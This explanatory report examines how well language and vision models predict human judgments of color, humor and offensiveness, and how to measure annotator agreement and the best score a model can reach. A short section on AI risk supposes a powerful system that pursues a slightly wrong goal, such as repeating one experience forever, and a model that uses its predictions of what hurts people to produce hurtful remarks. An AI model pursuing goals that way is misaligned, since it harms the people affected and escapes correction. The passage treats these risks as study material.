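# How well machines learn what people find funny, beautiful, disgusting and offensive, and what this shows about learning moral concepts

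## Why funny, beautiful, disgusting and offensive are compared with color and morality

Whether a joke is funny, a painting beautiful, a smell disgusting or a remark offensive depends, at least in part, on how people react to it. Researchers collect many such reactions and train machines to predict them. Some of this work is practical, such as keeping abuse off a website, but it also bears on how much of human values a machine can learn. Color depends on human reactions too, and machines have learned it fairly well. Moral concepts such as *wrong* may also depend on human reactions, but people disagree sharply about what a machine can learn about them. Funniness, beauty, disgust and offensiveness lie somewhere between color and morality, because people disagree about them more than about color and culture shapes them more.

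Some people laugh at the pun "I used to hate facial hair, but then it grew on me," some groan, and someone who has just started learning English may not notice the joke. To judge it correctly, a machine would have to spot the two meanings of "grew on me" and know how people feel about puns. It would also have to know which people's reactions to predict, because a ten-year-old, a professional comedian and the average of a thousand strangers may well give three different scores. The person or group whose reaction a model has to predict is its *target*. Until somebody chooses a target, the machine has no single answer to learn about whether the joke is funny. One might also hold that the joke is bad however many people laugh, in which case counting laughs is the wrong method.

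### Concepts that depend on reactions

Philosophers call these concepts *response-dependent*. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989 for concepts like *red*, and Philip Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the usual formula: a thing is red if and only if it is such that it would look red under normal conditions. The link has to hold a priori, which means that anyone who understands the word can see it without doing an experiment. Written generally, with C for the concept and R for the reaction:

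> A thing is C if and only if suitable people, in suitable conditions, would react to it with R.

Here is one way to fill it in for four concepts.

- A thing is *red* if and only if it would look red to people with normal color vision in daylight.
- A joke is *funny* if and only if it would amuse people who have a sense of humor, know the language and are in the mood for jokes.
- A thing is *disgusting* if and only if it would revolt people with working senses who are neither starving nor already sick.
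- An act is *wrong* if and only if informed and impartial people, thinking calmly, would disapprove of it.

Only the first of these is close to settled. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) also uses disapproval as the reaction for wrongness, but acknowledges that this is a simplification. A full account would have to specify which people and conditions count, and would probably need a more complex reaction than disapproval.

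If "suitable people" just means whoever gets the answer right, the formula is trivially true of every concept, even *square*. Pettit therefore requires a description of the conditions that doesn't depend on who gets the answer right. People have one for color. They want *red* to pick out the same feature of things for everybody, so they discount the appearances that get in the way of this, such as how a coat looks under a street lamp. With the pun, people disagree about whose reactions to discount. Some would say that a person who hates all puns lacks a sense of humor, and others that this person has a better one.

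Pettit's entry also describes two theories of why the formula is true. On the theory that Johnston explored, redness is the disposition to look red. On the rival theory, which Pettit favors, *red* may refer to a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light of different wavelengths, and the look of red things only explains how the word came to refer to that property. If the rival theory is right, an instrument could detect redness without consulting anyone, once people had settled which property they meant. Nobody has found a comparable physical property behind laughter, so a machine has to learn about people to learn *funny*.

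The reaction a thing causes can also differ from the reaction it deserves, called a *merited response*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* uses humor to explain the difference. On a simple dispositional view, whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions is funny. Fitting-attitude theorists agree that nobody can explain *funny* without mentioning amusement, but they add that even normal people in standard conditions can be amused by the wrong things. On their view, calling a joke funny means endorsing amusement at it, not predicting that people will be amused. If someone pays an audience to laugh, for example, the audience has a good reason to laugh, but the joke is no better than before. Ratings record what amused people, and philosophers disagree about how much that reveals about what merits amusement.

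Concepts also differ in who ought to have the reaction. The newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the awesome, which merits awe from anyone, with the shameful, which merits shame only from the person who did the deed or someone close to them. A slur might merit offense from everyone who hears it, or mainly from the people it insults, so someone building a dataset on offensiveness has to decide whom to ask.

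### Color as the reference case

This report often uses the following terms from machine learning. *Annotators* are people who rate or label items for a dataset. A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text, and a *vision-language model* also takes images as input. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of one task, such as several thousand rated jokes.

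Color is the easy case because most people see it in much the same way, and a test can detect the main exception, color blindness. Color scientists also have a map of human color vision, CIELAB, in which the distance between two colors approximates how different they look, while no such map exists for jokes. CIELAB is based on experiments in which people matched colors, so it still depends on human reactions. But Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* that a computer can now work out many right answers without an annotator.

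In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models, could predict people's sensory judgments from text alone. They used a method from cognitive psychology, described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), in which researchers ask how similar two things are, repeat this for many pairs, and collect the answers in a table from which they can derive a map such as the color wheel. For color, the models were given only the codes that web designers use for 14 shades, such as #FF0000 for red, and three example pairs that people had rated. Each model rated every pair ten times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared the averages with human ratings. The correlation was .89 for GPT-4 and above .6 for all three models, where 1 is a perfect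 match and 0 is no relation.

GPT-4 did even better on musical pitch, at .92. The best scores for taste and for the timbre of instruments were only .54 and .42, both from GPT-3.5. A low score does not always mean that the machine did badly. GPT-4 reached .57 on the similarity of spoken consonants, while two halves of the human raters agreed at only .46. The color result calls for caution because the human ratings came from the published literature, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them. The pitch and consonant ratings were new.

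A correlation of .89 can also hide errors, since a model can score well by placing reds near reds and blues near blues, even if it scrambles the shades within each family. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, ran a stricter test with 93 colors, 426 people with typical color vision and 257 people with red-green color blindness. By ordinary correlation, GPT-4 matched the typical group at .77, only slightly above the .71 reached by distances in CIELAB alone. The researchers then removed the color labels and had an algorithm pair up the colors using only the pattern of similarities. It paired 91.4% of the colors correctly for GPT-4, compared with 11.8% for GPT-3.5, 4.3% for CIELAB and about 1% by chance.

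The same procedure failed with the color-blind group. GPT-4's colors matched the color-blind group's no better than chance, and the typical group's colors matched them at 7.5%. GPT-4 had learned the color space of one population, the one that happens to count as suitable in the formula for *red*. People don't much mind this with color, but they could obviously object to a humor model that had learned one population's taste and missed another's.

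Newer models can be shown the colors themselves. Yue and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, including three that were frontier models in April 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They showed each model three patches and asked which of two pairs differed more. Those three models were right in 88 to 92% of 24 cases. The models did much worse at naming colors. Given eleven basic color words to choose from, no model gave the reference name more than 37.5% of the time, and nearly all of them misnamed yellow, purple and brown patches even in neutral daylight. The test may be partly responsible, since its reference names came from a formula and no people took it for comparison. But Marjieh and colleagues also found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared GPT-4 with people in 2023. On an index of how far two sets of color names agree, GPT-4 scored .59 with English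 speakers, while separate groups of English speakers scored about .75 with each other.

Color naming depends partly on convention, so a model has to learn the conventions of a particular community. GPT-4 learned some of them. When Marjieh and colleagues asked it in Russian, it split blues into a light and a dark category, as Russian speakers do.

Culture matters even more when people are asked what color a word brings to mind. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 325 people to choose from a board of 480 colors for words from a list of 100. They gave the same task to 162 vision-language models trained to match images with captions. The models came close to people on foods and plants but were far off on abstract, subjective and pop-culture words, often defaulting to blue. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, and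 they tended to choose yellow for *tractor* because of a popular song, although real tractors are more often red or green. So the same kind of model can do well or badly on the same 480 colors, depending on whether the answer comes from how things look or from associations that a group of people shares.

### Complex and fragile values

The comparison with morality matters because of a dispute about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that human value is *complex*, meaning that no short description captures it, and *fragile*, meaning that losing a part of it could lose most of what matters. In the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Suppose someone builds a powerful system to maximize good experiences but forgets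 that people want variety. The system might meet its goal by finding the single best experience and repeating it forever.

Others point out that models learn to recognize dogs from examples, even though nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a dog. Perhaps models can learn *funny* and *wrong* in the same way, even though these concepts are also hard to define. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, questioned the claim that value is fragile, doubting that any gap at all between a description of the good and the good itself means losing everything.

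Complexity bears on whether a machine can learn a concept at all, and data on jokes or disgust are fairly direct evidence about that. If models predict laughter well, then lacking a short definition and depending on human reactions do not by themselves make a concept unlearnable. Fragility is about how much worse the outcome gets when the goal is slightly off. That depends on how hard the system pushes toward its goal, whether anyone can still correct it, and what "slightly" means, since two descriptions that look nearly identical to a person may be far apart inside a neural network. A good score at predicting ratings is weak evidence about fragility, which is one reason people still argue over whether GPT-4's grasp of human values counts against Yudkowsky.

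The comparison also assumes that morality works at least somewhat like color. Philosophers who think an act is wrong regardless of how anyone reacts to it, just as a ball is round regardless of whether anyone sees it, will find the data on jokes less informative about morality.

### Three senses of learning a concept

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three meanings of "learning a concept": predicting people's judgments, representing the concept internally, and using it to guide action.

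Most of the color studies measured prediction, and almost every dataset of ratings can be used to measure it. A model can predict well for the wrong reasons. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. Snow was a *proxy*, a measurable feature that goes along with a concept without being the same as it, and it fails when a wolf is photographed on grass. A humor model could use the length of a joke as a proxy in the same way.

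Between input and output, a language model passes text through layers, each of which represents it as long lists of numbers. Researchers can check whether colors that look alike get similar numbers. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, did this by giving color codes to models including Llama 3 and Gemma. In the early-middle layers the colors formed a ring much like the human color wheel, which decayed in later layers. Words for emotions also formed a humanlike arrangement, by pleasantness and intensity, and it lasted longer. Singh and Chopra warn against concluding from these results that the models perceive as humans do.

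*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found a weaker match using six models and color descriptions such as "dark green" in several languages. The match between the models' arrangement of colors and CIELAB was mostly between 0 and 0.2, where 1 is perfect. For the descriptions, it fell by about 80% between its peak and the last layer. Both studies found this rise and fall, but they gave the models different inputs and used different methods. Singh and Chopra used only the last piece of each text, a choice that Loyola and colleagues found unstable. How clearly a color wheel shows up inside a language model seems to depend quite a lot on the inputs and method.

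Yet when Loyola and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers in a single layer, it distinguished warm colors from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So a model can contain enough information to judge a color even if its overall arrangement of colors is quite unlike a person's. Part of the probe's accuracy may come from color words in the descriptions, since a word like "green" reveals the answer. Training on captioned images may make a model's arrangement of colors more like a person's. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) cites a comparison by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi of 16 neural networks with human judgments of 93 colors, in which only the models trained on captioned images matched people in fine detail.

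Guidance is the sense that matters most for Yudkowsky's thesis, because the thesis is about systems that act. A con artist may predict moral disapproval better than most honest people, but uses the skill to avoid getting caught. A model that can predict exactly which remarks will hurt people could either withhold those remarks or produce them. Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines need shared concepts before they can share values, so prediction and representation are worth having. They also warn that a humanlike representation does not guarantee that a model uses the concept as people do.

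Even in the color tests, a model sometimes named a color correctly and still made the wrong choice. In one task from Yue and colleagues, each model saw two copies of a color chart, one of them tinted, and had to name the tint and pick the untinted chart. Claude Opus 4.7 named the tint correctly in all 24 pairs but picked the right chart in only 16. The researchers do not know why, though the wording of the prompt may have contributed.

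## How to measure agreement among people and the best score a model can reach

A model's score on human ratings means little unless we know how much people agree with each other. The *agreement limit* is the highest score a model can reach on a target, given how much people disagree and how noisy their ratings are.

To find the best score a model can reach, researchers choose a target, the items and the rating scale, collect ratings (preferably twice from each person), measure agreement and derive the limit. They score the model last because each choice changes the numbers, and someone who already knows the score can pick the options that make it look best. In psychology, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that agreement in a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect,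 depending on the statistic.

### Choosing the target

A model can try to predict the judgments of one person, a group or a panel of qualified judges, or the mean rating from many annotators (the *crowd average*). An app that recommends jokes needs to predict each user's taste, while the crowd average would probably be enough for the publisher of a joke calendar. A group is the natural target when a reaction depends on something its members share, such as being the people a slur insults.

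The instructions to annotators also affect what their ratings measure, sometimes unintentionally. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked one group of people to judge artworks and faces by their own taste and another group to judge them by other people's taste. The question "How funny is this?" doesn't specify whose taste to use. An annotator who hates puns may still rate one 5 out of 7 because they know most people like it.

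David Hume makes the classic case for qualified judges in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He grants that tastes vary enormously, but points out that nobody takes seriously a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He argues that most people judge beauty imperfectly, and that the standard is the joint verdict of the few who have good sense, a delicate imagination, practice, experience in comparing works, and no prejudice. He compares this to color, where people take an object's true color to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight.

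This looks circular if we can recognize good judges only by the fact that they like good works. Defining "suitable people" as whoever gets the answer right is circular in the same way. Hume replies that whether somebody has these qualities is a question of fact, and he retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one might check. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a cask of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap.

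A humor researcher could run a similar check by keeping only annotators who can explain both meanings of "grew on me". That would remove people who missed the joke, but it wouldn't help to choose between someone who loves puns and someone who can't stand them. Hume accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. So even excellent judges will disagree somewhat, which limits how closely a model can match their verdicts. Hume is much less tolerant of moral differences. He thinks a poem that depicts vicious conduct without condemning it is flawed, even if the poet's own age saw nothing wrong with it.

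### Choosing the items and collecting ratings twice

Two studies of the same concept can report quite different agreement, even if their raters don't differ, because they use different items or rating scales. *Shared taste* is the part of people's ratings that they have in common, and *personal taste* is the part that is stable within a person but differs between people. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) reports that the shared part grew when the faces were more diverse and when people answered yes or no instead of using a scale with several points. The shared part was larger than the personal part for simple judgments such as masculinity, and smaller for harder ones such as trustworthiness.

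Ratings also contain noise. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* treats a person's answer as a random draw from the answers they might have given. Someone who rates a joke 5 today may rate it 4 next month, even if their taste hasn't changed.

Suppose Ana rates a pun 6 and Ben rates it 2. Ben may dislike puns, or he may just have been tired. If each gives it about the same rating again a month later, the difference is probably one of taste. Without the second round, nobody can tell, even with more jokes or more people. As ten Hove and colleagues explain, when each person rates each item only once, personal taste and random error are combined in the same term of the equation.

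Here is an invented example with round numbers. A large number of people rate the same hundred jokes from 1 to 7, and rate them again a month later. The researcher subtracts each person's own average, so that it makes no difference if some people give everything high marks. What remains of each rating has three parts:

> rating = shared taste for the joke + this person's own taste for the joke + noise

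The *variance* of the ratings measures their spread as the average squared distance from the mean. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. The researcher can set this total to 1 and calculate each part's share from two correlations.

- Ratings by two different people correlate at 0.30. They have only the shared taste in common, so shared taste makes up 0.30 of the variance.
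- One person's ratings from the two rounds correlate at 0.70. These have both the shared and the personal taste in common, so personal taste makes up 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.
- The rest, 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, is noise.

With only one round, the researcher would know that shared taste accounts for 0.30 but not how to divide the other 0.70. It could all be personal taste, which a model might learn, or all noise, which no model could learn. Researchers usually estimate these parts by fitting a statistical model with separate terms for items, people, rounds and their combinations, as in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*. In the second round, people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

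### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is *percent agreement*, the percentage of items to which two people give the same label. But people can agree by luck. If two people each choose nine in ten jokes at random and call them unfunny, they will agree on 82% of the jokes on average.

*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for luck:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

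Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two judges, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six items, five labeled 0 and one labeled 1. Together they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times, so two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ 44.2% of the time. Meg and Owen differ on 40% of the items. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or about 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

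Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. It can also count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same table of ratings by four people gives an alpha of 0.743 if the numbers are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced points. For the hundred jokes, alpha would be about 0.30 if the scale is treated as evenly spaced. Social scientists often want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on a set of labels, but that rule suits tasks in which a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. With jokes, a low alpha may just mean that people have different tastes.

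The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. For one annotator, it is

> ICC for one annotator = shared / (shared + personal + noise) = 0.30 / 1 = 0.30

When researchers average over several annotators, the shared taste stays as it was while personal tastes and noise partly cancel out. With k annotators, their variance shrinks to a kth of its size. For ten annotators:

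> ICC for the average of ten = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/10) = 0.30 / 0.37 = 0.81

This second figure is the *reliability* of the average. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the same answer directly from the ICC for one annotator, r:

> reliability of an average of k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 0.81

The formula also corrects the common method of splitting the annotators into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. On the jokes, two groups of five would correlate at 0.68, which is the reliability of five people's average. Applying the formula with k = 2 and r = 0.68 brings the reliability back to 0.81 for all ten people.

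Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used. One important difference between the forms is whether they treat it as disagreement when some people rate everything higher than others do. In the joke example, the researcher removed those differences between raters. If the differences had stayed in and raised the total variance from 1.00 to 1.20, an ICC that counts them as disagreement would be 0.30/1.20 = 0.25, and one that ignores them would still be 0.30.

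To compare the two kinds of taste with each other, Johannes Hönekopp proposed an index in a 2006 study of attractive faces. It leaves out noise and asks how much of the stable variance is personal:

> personal-taste index = personal / (shared + personal) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57

Above 0.50, personal taste matters more than shared taste. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people describe the effects of artworks, describes a second version that also counts differences in how generous people are. Including the extra 0.20 gives 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. Which version is better depends on whether a generous rater really enjoys the jokes more or just uses the scale differently, and we can't tell which from ratings alone. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* cautiously leaves generosity out of personal taste.

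### Deriving the limit

Suppose a model has learned the shared taste perfectly, so that its prediction for each joke is exactly the shared part, S. One person's rating is S plus a remainder R, which consists of personal taste and noise and is unrelated to S. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since R is unrelated to S, the covariance of S with S + R is simply the variance of S, and therefore

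> limit = Var(S) / √(Var(S) × Var(S + R)) = √(Var(S) / Var(S + R))

In words, the limit is the square root of the share of the variance that the model is in a position to know. For the jokes this gives:

- 0.55 against one person's ratings, if the model knows only the shared taste (√0.30);
- 0.84 against one person's ratings, if it also knows that person's taste (√0.70);
- 0.90 against the average of ten annotators, if it knows the shared taste (√0.81).

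The limit for a model that has learned a group's taste falls in between. If people from the same region shared 0.15 of the 0.40 for personal taste, a model that had learned the region's taste could reach √0.45 = 0.67 against one person from that region. A model that had somehow learned the tastes of all ten annotators could reach 0.96 against their average, but those ten are usually meant to represent a larger public.

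The number of annotators makes a big difference to the limit for an average, even though nobody's taste has changed:

| Annotators per joke | Reliability of their average | Agreement limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In real datasets, some items are noisier than others or have more ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the same square root for that case and shows how to estimate it from a single round of ratings. The method starts with the variance of the items' averages, which would be 0.37 for jokes with ten ratings each. It then estimates how much of that variance is error by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings and averaging the results over all items, which gives 0.07. Subtracting leaves 0.30, so the limit is √(0.30/0.37), or 0.90 as before. Cumlin suggests using at least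 50 items with at least three ratings each. A single round is enough because the target is the crowd average, for which personal taste and noise both count as error.

If the estimate is right, its square should equal the correlation between two separate groups rating the same items. Cumlin tested this on existing datasets by splitting the raters into two halves. For movie ratings, the method predicted a correlation of 0.734, and the actual correlation between the halves was 0.728. The match was looser for one collection of speech clips, at 0.258 against 0.297.

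A perfect model can thus agree with a crowd better than a second crowd would. Two averages of ten people correlate at 0.81 because both contain error, while a perfect model's predictions contain none and correlate with either average at 0.90, the square root of 0.81. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models predict the emotions that images evoke, used the correlation between two halves of the raters as the limit, without taking the square root. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 98% or more of that limit for several emotions but only 56 to 68% for arousal, meaning how stirring an image is. Using the square root would lower all these percentages somewhat, so the weakness on arousal is, if anything, understated.

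In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.57 on spoken consonants, which was above the 0.46 at which two halves of the human raters agreed but below the limit on a model's score. If 0.46 was the plain correlation between the two halves, the average of all the raters had a reliability of 0.63 and the limit was 0.79. If the researchers had already corrected the 0.46 for splitting the group, the limit was 0.68.

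### Scoring the model

"Human-level" performance is often defined as how well one annotator's ratings correlate with the average of the others, which is a low standard for a model. On the jokes, a typical person would reach a correlation of 0.49 with the average of ten other people, and a perfect model would reach 0.90. A model that scored 0.60 would predict the average better than most individual people, but would still be far below the 0.90 that is possible. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also distinguishes matching a typical rater from matching an ideal model, although it gives the ideal model's limit as the ICC of the average, without taking the square root.

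When a model gives everyone the same prediction but is scored against each person's answers, researchers can estimate upper and lower bounds on the best score it can reach. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does this by predicting each person's answers from the group's average. The resulting score is above the true limit if the average includes the person's own answers, and below it if the average leaves them out. With ten people rating the jokes, the bounds would be 0.61 and 0.49, and the true limit is 0.55.

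A score above the limit usually means that something went wrong, unless the model has learned something about individual people's tastes. A model that scores 0.65 against individual people's ratings of jokes may have done so, since the shared taste alone allows only 0.55. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) recommends dividing each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the limit from one group and scoring the model on the other, so that the limit doesn't adapt to noise in the labels used for scoring. If the model still scores clearly above the limit, the paper's rule is to suspect that the limit is too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the limit and the score were calculated by different procedures, and superhuman performance is not among the explanations it lists.

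Low scores can reflect both disagreement among people and errors by the model. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe images look correlated with human ratings at only 0.262. People disagreed so much about the images that the highest correlation a model could reach would be 0.366 with one rating per image and 0.780 with ten. The images had about seven ratings each on average, and the model reached roughly 35% of the limit for that dataset. Better data would help, but most of the shortfall comes from the model.

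#### High correlations with an average

A model that perfectly predicted people's shared taste in jokes, but nothing about their individual tastes, would correlate at 0.99 with the average ratings of a hundred people and at 0.55 with the ratings of any one of them. Reporting only the first number would suggest that people agree about jokes and that the model can predict what they like. Real ratings show a similar gap. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, average beauty ratings of images correlated at 0.976 between random halves of the participants, but one participant's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

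A large gap between the ICC for the average and the ICC for one annotator is the sign to look for. If a paper gives only the ICC for the average, a reader can calculate the other by reversing the Spearman–Brown formula. When the average of k annotators has reliability R, the reliability of one annotator is R / (k − (k − 1) × R), so the 0.81 for ten people corresponds to 0.30 for one.

#### Easy items

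Hume noticed that people forget the saying that there is no disputing about tastes when two works are very unequal in quality, and remember it when they are close. Ranking Milton above Ogilby, for example, is easy and doesn't show much taste. A dataset full of such unequal pairs therefore produces high agreement and high scores.

Suppose half of the jokes come from professional comedians and half are failed attempts. Their average ratings differ by two standard deviations, and the mix of tastes and noise within each half is the same as before. The difference between the halves adds 1 to the shared variance. A model that can tell the professional jokes from the failed ones, but can't rank the jokes within either half, would correlate with the average of ten annotators at √(1/1.37) = 0.85. That is 88% of the limit, which has risen to 0.97, even though the model's correlation within each half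 is zero.

Scoring the model separately on items of similar quality exposes this problem, which dividing by the limit doesn't. If the score falls much more than the limit, much of the model's overall score came from easy contrasts. In Cumlin's example from speech quality, a model called DNSMOS Pro scored 0.873 on all clips, against a limit of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, it scored 0.392, against a limit of 0.701. The lower limit accounts for some of the drop, but the model still went from about 92% of the limit to about 56%.

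#### Majority labels

Many datasets keep only the label that most annotators chose. Suppose ten people label a hundred remarks as offensive or not, and all ten agree on eighty of them. On the other twenty, the same three people, who belong to the group the remarks insult, choose "offensive" and the other seven don't, so the majority label is "not offensive". A model that reproduces the majority labels will score 100% against those labels and 94% against all the individual labels, even though it is wrong for those three people on all twenty disputed remarks.

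When disagreement is systematic, the same people keep ending up in the minority, whereas noise would scatter the dissenting votes over all ten annotators. Researchers can look for this pattern by comparing agreement within groups to agreement between them, and by reporting the model's score for each group or person. Some have done the latter by rescoring toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive comments, against individual annotators. Neither check is possible if the dataset's creators threw away the individual labels. Hiring more annotators won't help if the mix stays the same, since a thousand people divided seven to three produce the same majority labels as ten. The color study by Kawakita and colleagues analyzed color-blind participants separately and found that GPT-4 failed to match them, which the researchers could easily have missed in a pooled average.

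## Humor: predicting what people find funny

A model could recognize the pun about facial hair as a joke, explain it, rank it against other jokes, or predict whether a particular person will laugh at it. People call all four tasks "understanding humor", which makes the published results look more contradictory than they are.

By 2021, models could distinguish jokes from other short texts almost perfectly, and they have since become good at explaining jokes. Ranking jokes is harder. The best models match experts at guessing which of two cartoon captions a crowd liked more, but models and experts are both often wrong when the captions are close in quality. Models have done worst at predicting what an individual stranger will pick, doing only slightly better than chance.

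### Detecting jokes and rating them

*SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes HaHackathon, a competition that 63 teams entered. The organizers collected 10,000 short texts, most of them tweets, and twenty American annotators aged 18 to 70 labeled each one. Annotators first said whether the text was meant to be humorous. If they said yes, they rated how funny it was from 1 to 5, or chose "I don't get it", which counted as 0.

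The best system at detecting jokes had an F1 score of 0.985 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of jokes a system detects with the share of its detections that are correct.) A simple program that only counted words reached 0.884, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect most jokes. The top systems still had trouble with irony. For example, they produced mixed results on "If alcohol influences short-term memory, what does alcohol do?", which most annotators recognized as a joke.

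The annotators also agreed well about what was a joke, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.736. This was partly because the organizers told them to look for the form of a joke, such as a setup and a punchline, and replaced anyone who recognized fewer than 60% of a set of obvious jokes. The annotators agreed much less about how funny the jokes were, with an alpha of 0.124.

The same annotators' agreement on how offensive the texts were was 0.518. The comparison slightly overstates agreement on offense relative to humor, because a text that nobody minds gets a 0 from everyone and counts as agreement, while the average humor ratings leave out people who didn't see a joke. But 0.124 for humor is still very low. If we treat it as the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one annotator, a model that predicted the shared taste perfectly would correlate at about 0.35 with one person's ratings and about 0.86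 with the average of twenty people's ratings.

The organizers scored the predictions by their typical error (the root mean square), and the winning team's was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 5. That sounds accurate, but the jokes' averages don't differ much to begin with. The median variance of a joke's ratings was 1.79, from which we can make a rough estimate:

> variance between jokes = 1.79 × 0.124 / 0.876 = 0.25
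>
> noise in the average of twenty ratings = 1.79 / 20 = 0.09

A system that gave every joke the same average score would therefore have had a typical error of about √0.34 = 0.59. A perfect system would still have had an error of about √0.09 = 0.30, because the jokes' average ratings are noisy. By this estimate, the winner predicted somewhat more than a third of the predictable variance. The true figure may differ, since some jokes had fewer than twenty ratings.

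The teams also had to predict which jokes would be controversial, meaning that their ratings varied more than usual. None did this well. Five of the leading teams got exactly the score they would have got by calling every joke controversial. The winner was right 49% of the time, less than the 55% it would have achieved by calling no joke controversial.

Researchers could ask professionals instead of the public, but they would still have to choose which ones. Suppose seven comedy writers rate a set of jokes, and a researcher keeps only the three whose ratings spread most evenly over the scale. Their scores would cover the whole range from bad to good, which is convenient for a benchmark. But if the writers agree no better than the people in the earlier example, whose ICC was 0.30, the agreement limit falls from 0.87 with seven raters to 0.75 with three. The selection also excludes any writer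 who thought nearly all the jokes were bad, even though that judgment may have been correct.

### Explaining jokes

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) sorts theories of humor into three families. One traces laughter to feeling superior to someone, and another to relief from a constraint. The third, *incongruity-resolution theory*, holds that a joke brings together two things that don't fit and then lets the audience find a way in which they do. In a pun about facial hair, "grew on me" seems to mean that the speaker came to like it, until the listener notices that a beard also literally grows on a person.

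The theory fits *New Yorker* cartoons, most of which show something out of place. Every week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. The editors choose three finalists, sometimes from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. One winning caption, "Can you please pass the cow?", was for a cartoon with absurdly large mugs. To get the joke, a reader has to notice the size of the mugs and then work out how much milk that much coffee would need.

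Hessel and colleagues used the contest to test whether models could explain a caption "as if to a friend who doesn't 'get it' yet". They gave the May 2023 version of GPT-4 a written description of each cartoon and five sample explanations. Human judges preferred explanations written by a member of the team to GPT-4's in 68% of cases. GPT-4 often misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and one of the two says they are not a big fan of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation treated the hole as the modern architecture, but the joke is about the cave.

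GPT-4's explanations were compared with those of someone who had thought hard about these jokes. The team had first tried to get explanations from crowdworkers and found them unsatisfactory, so GPT-4's explanations might well have been better than a typical person's. Models were also improving quickly. Judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93% of cases.

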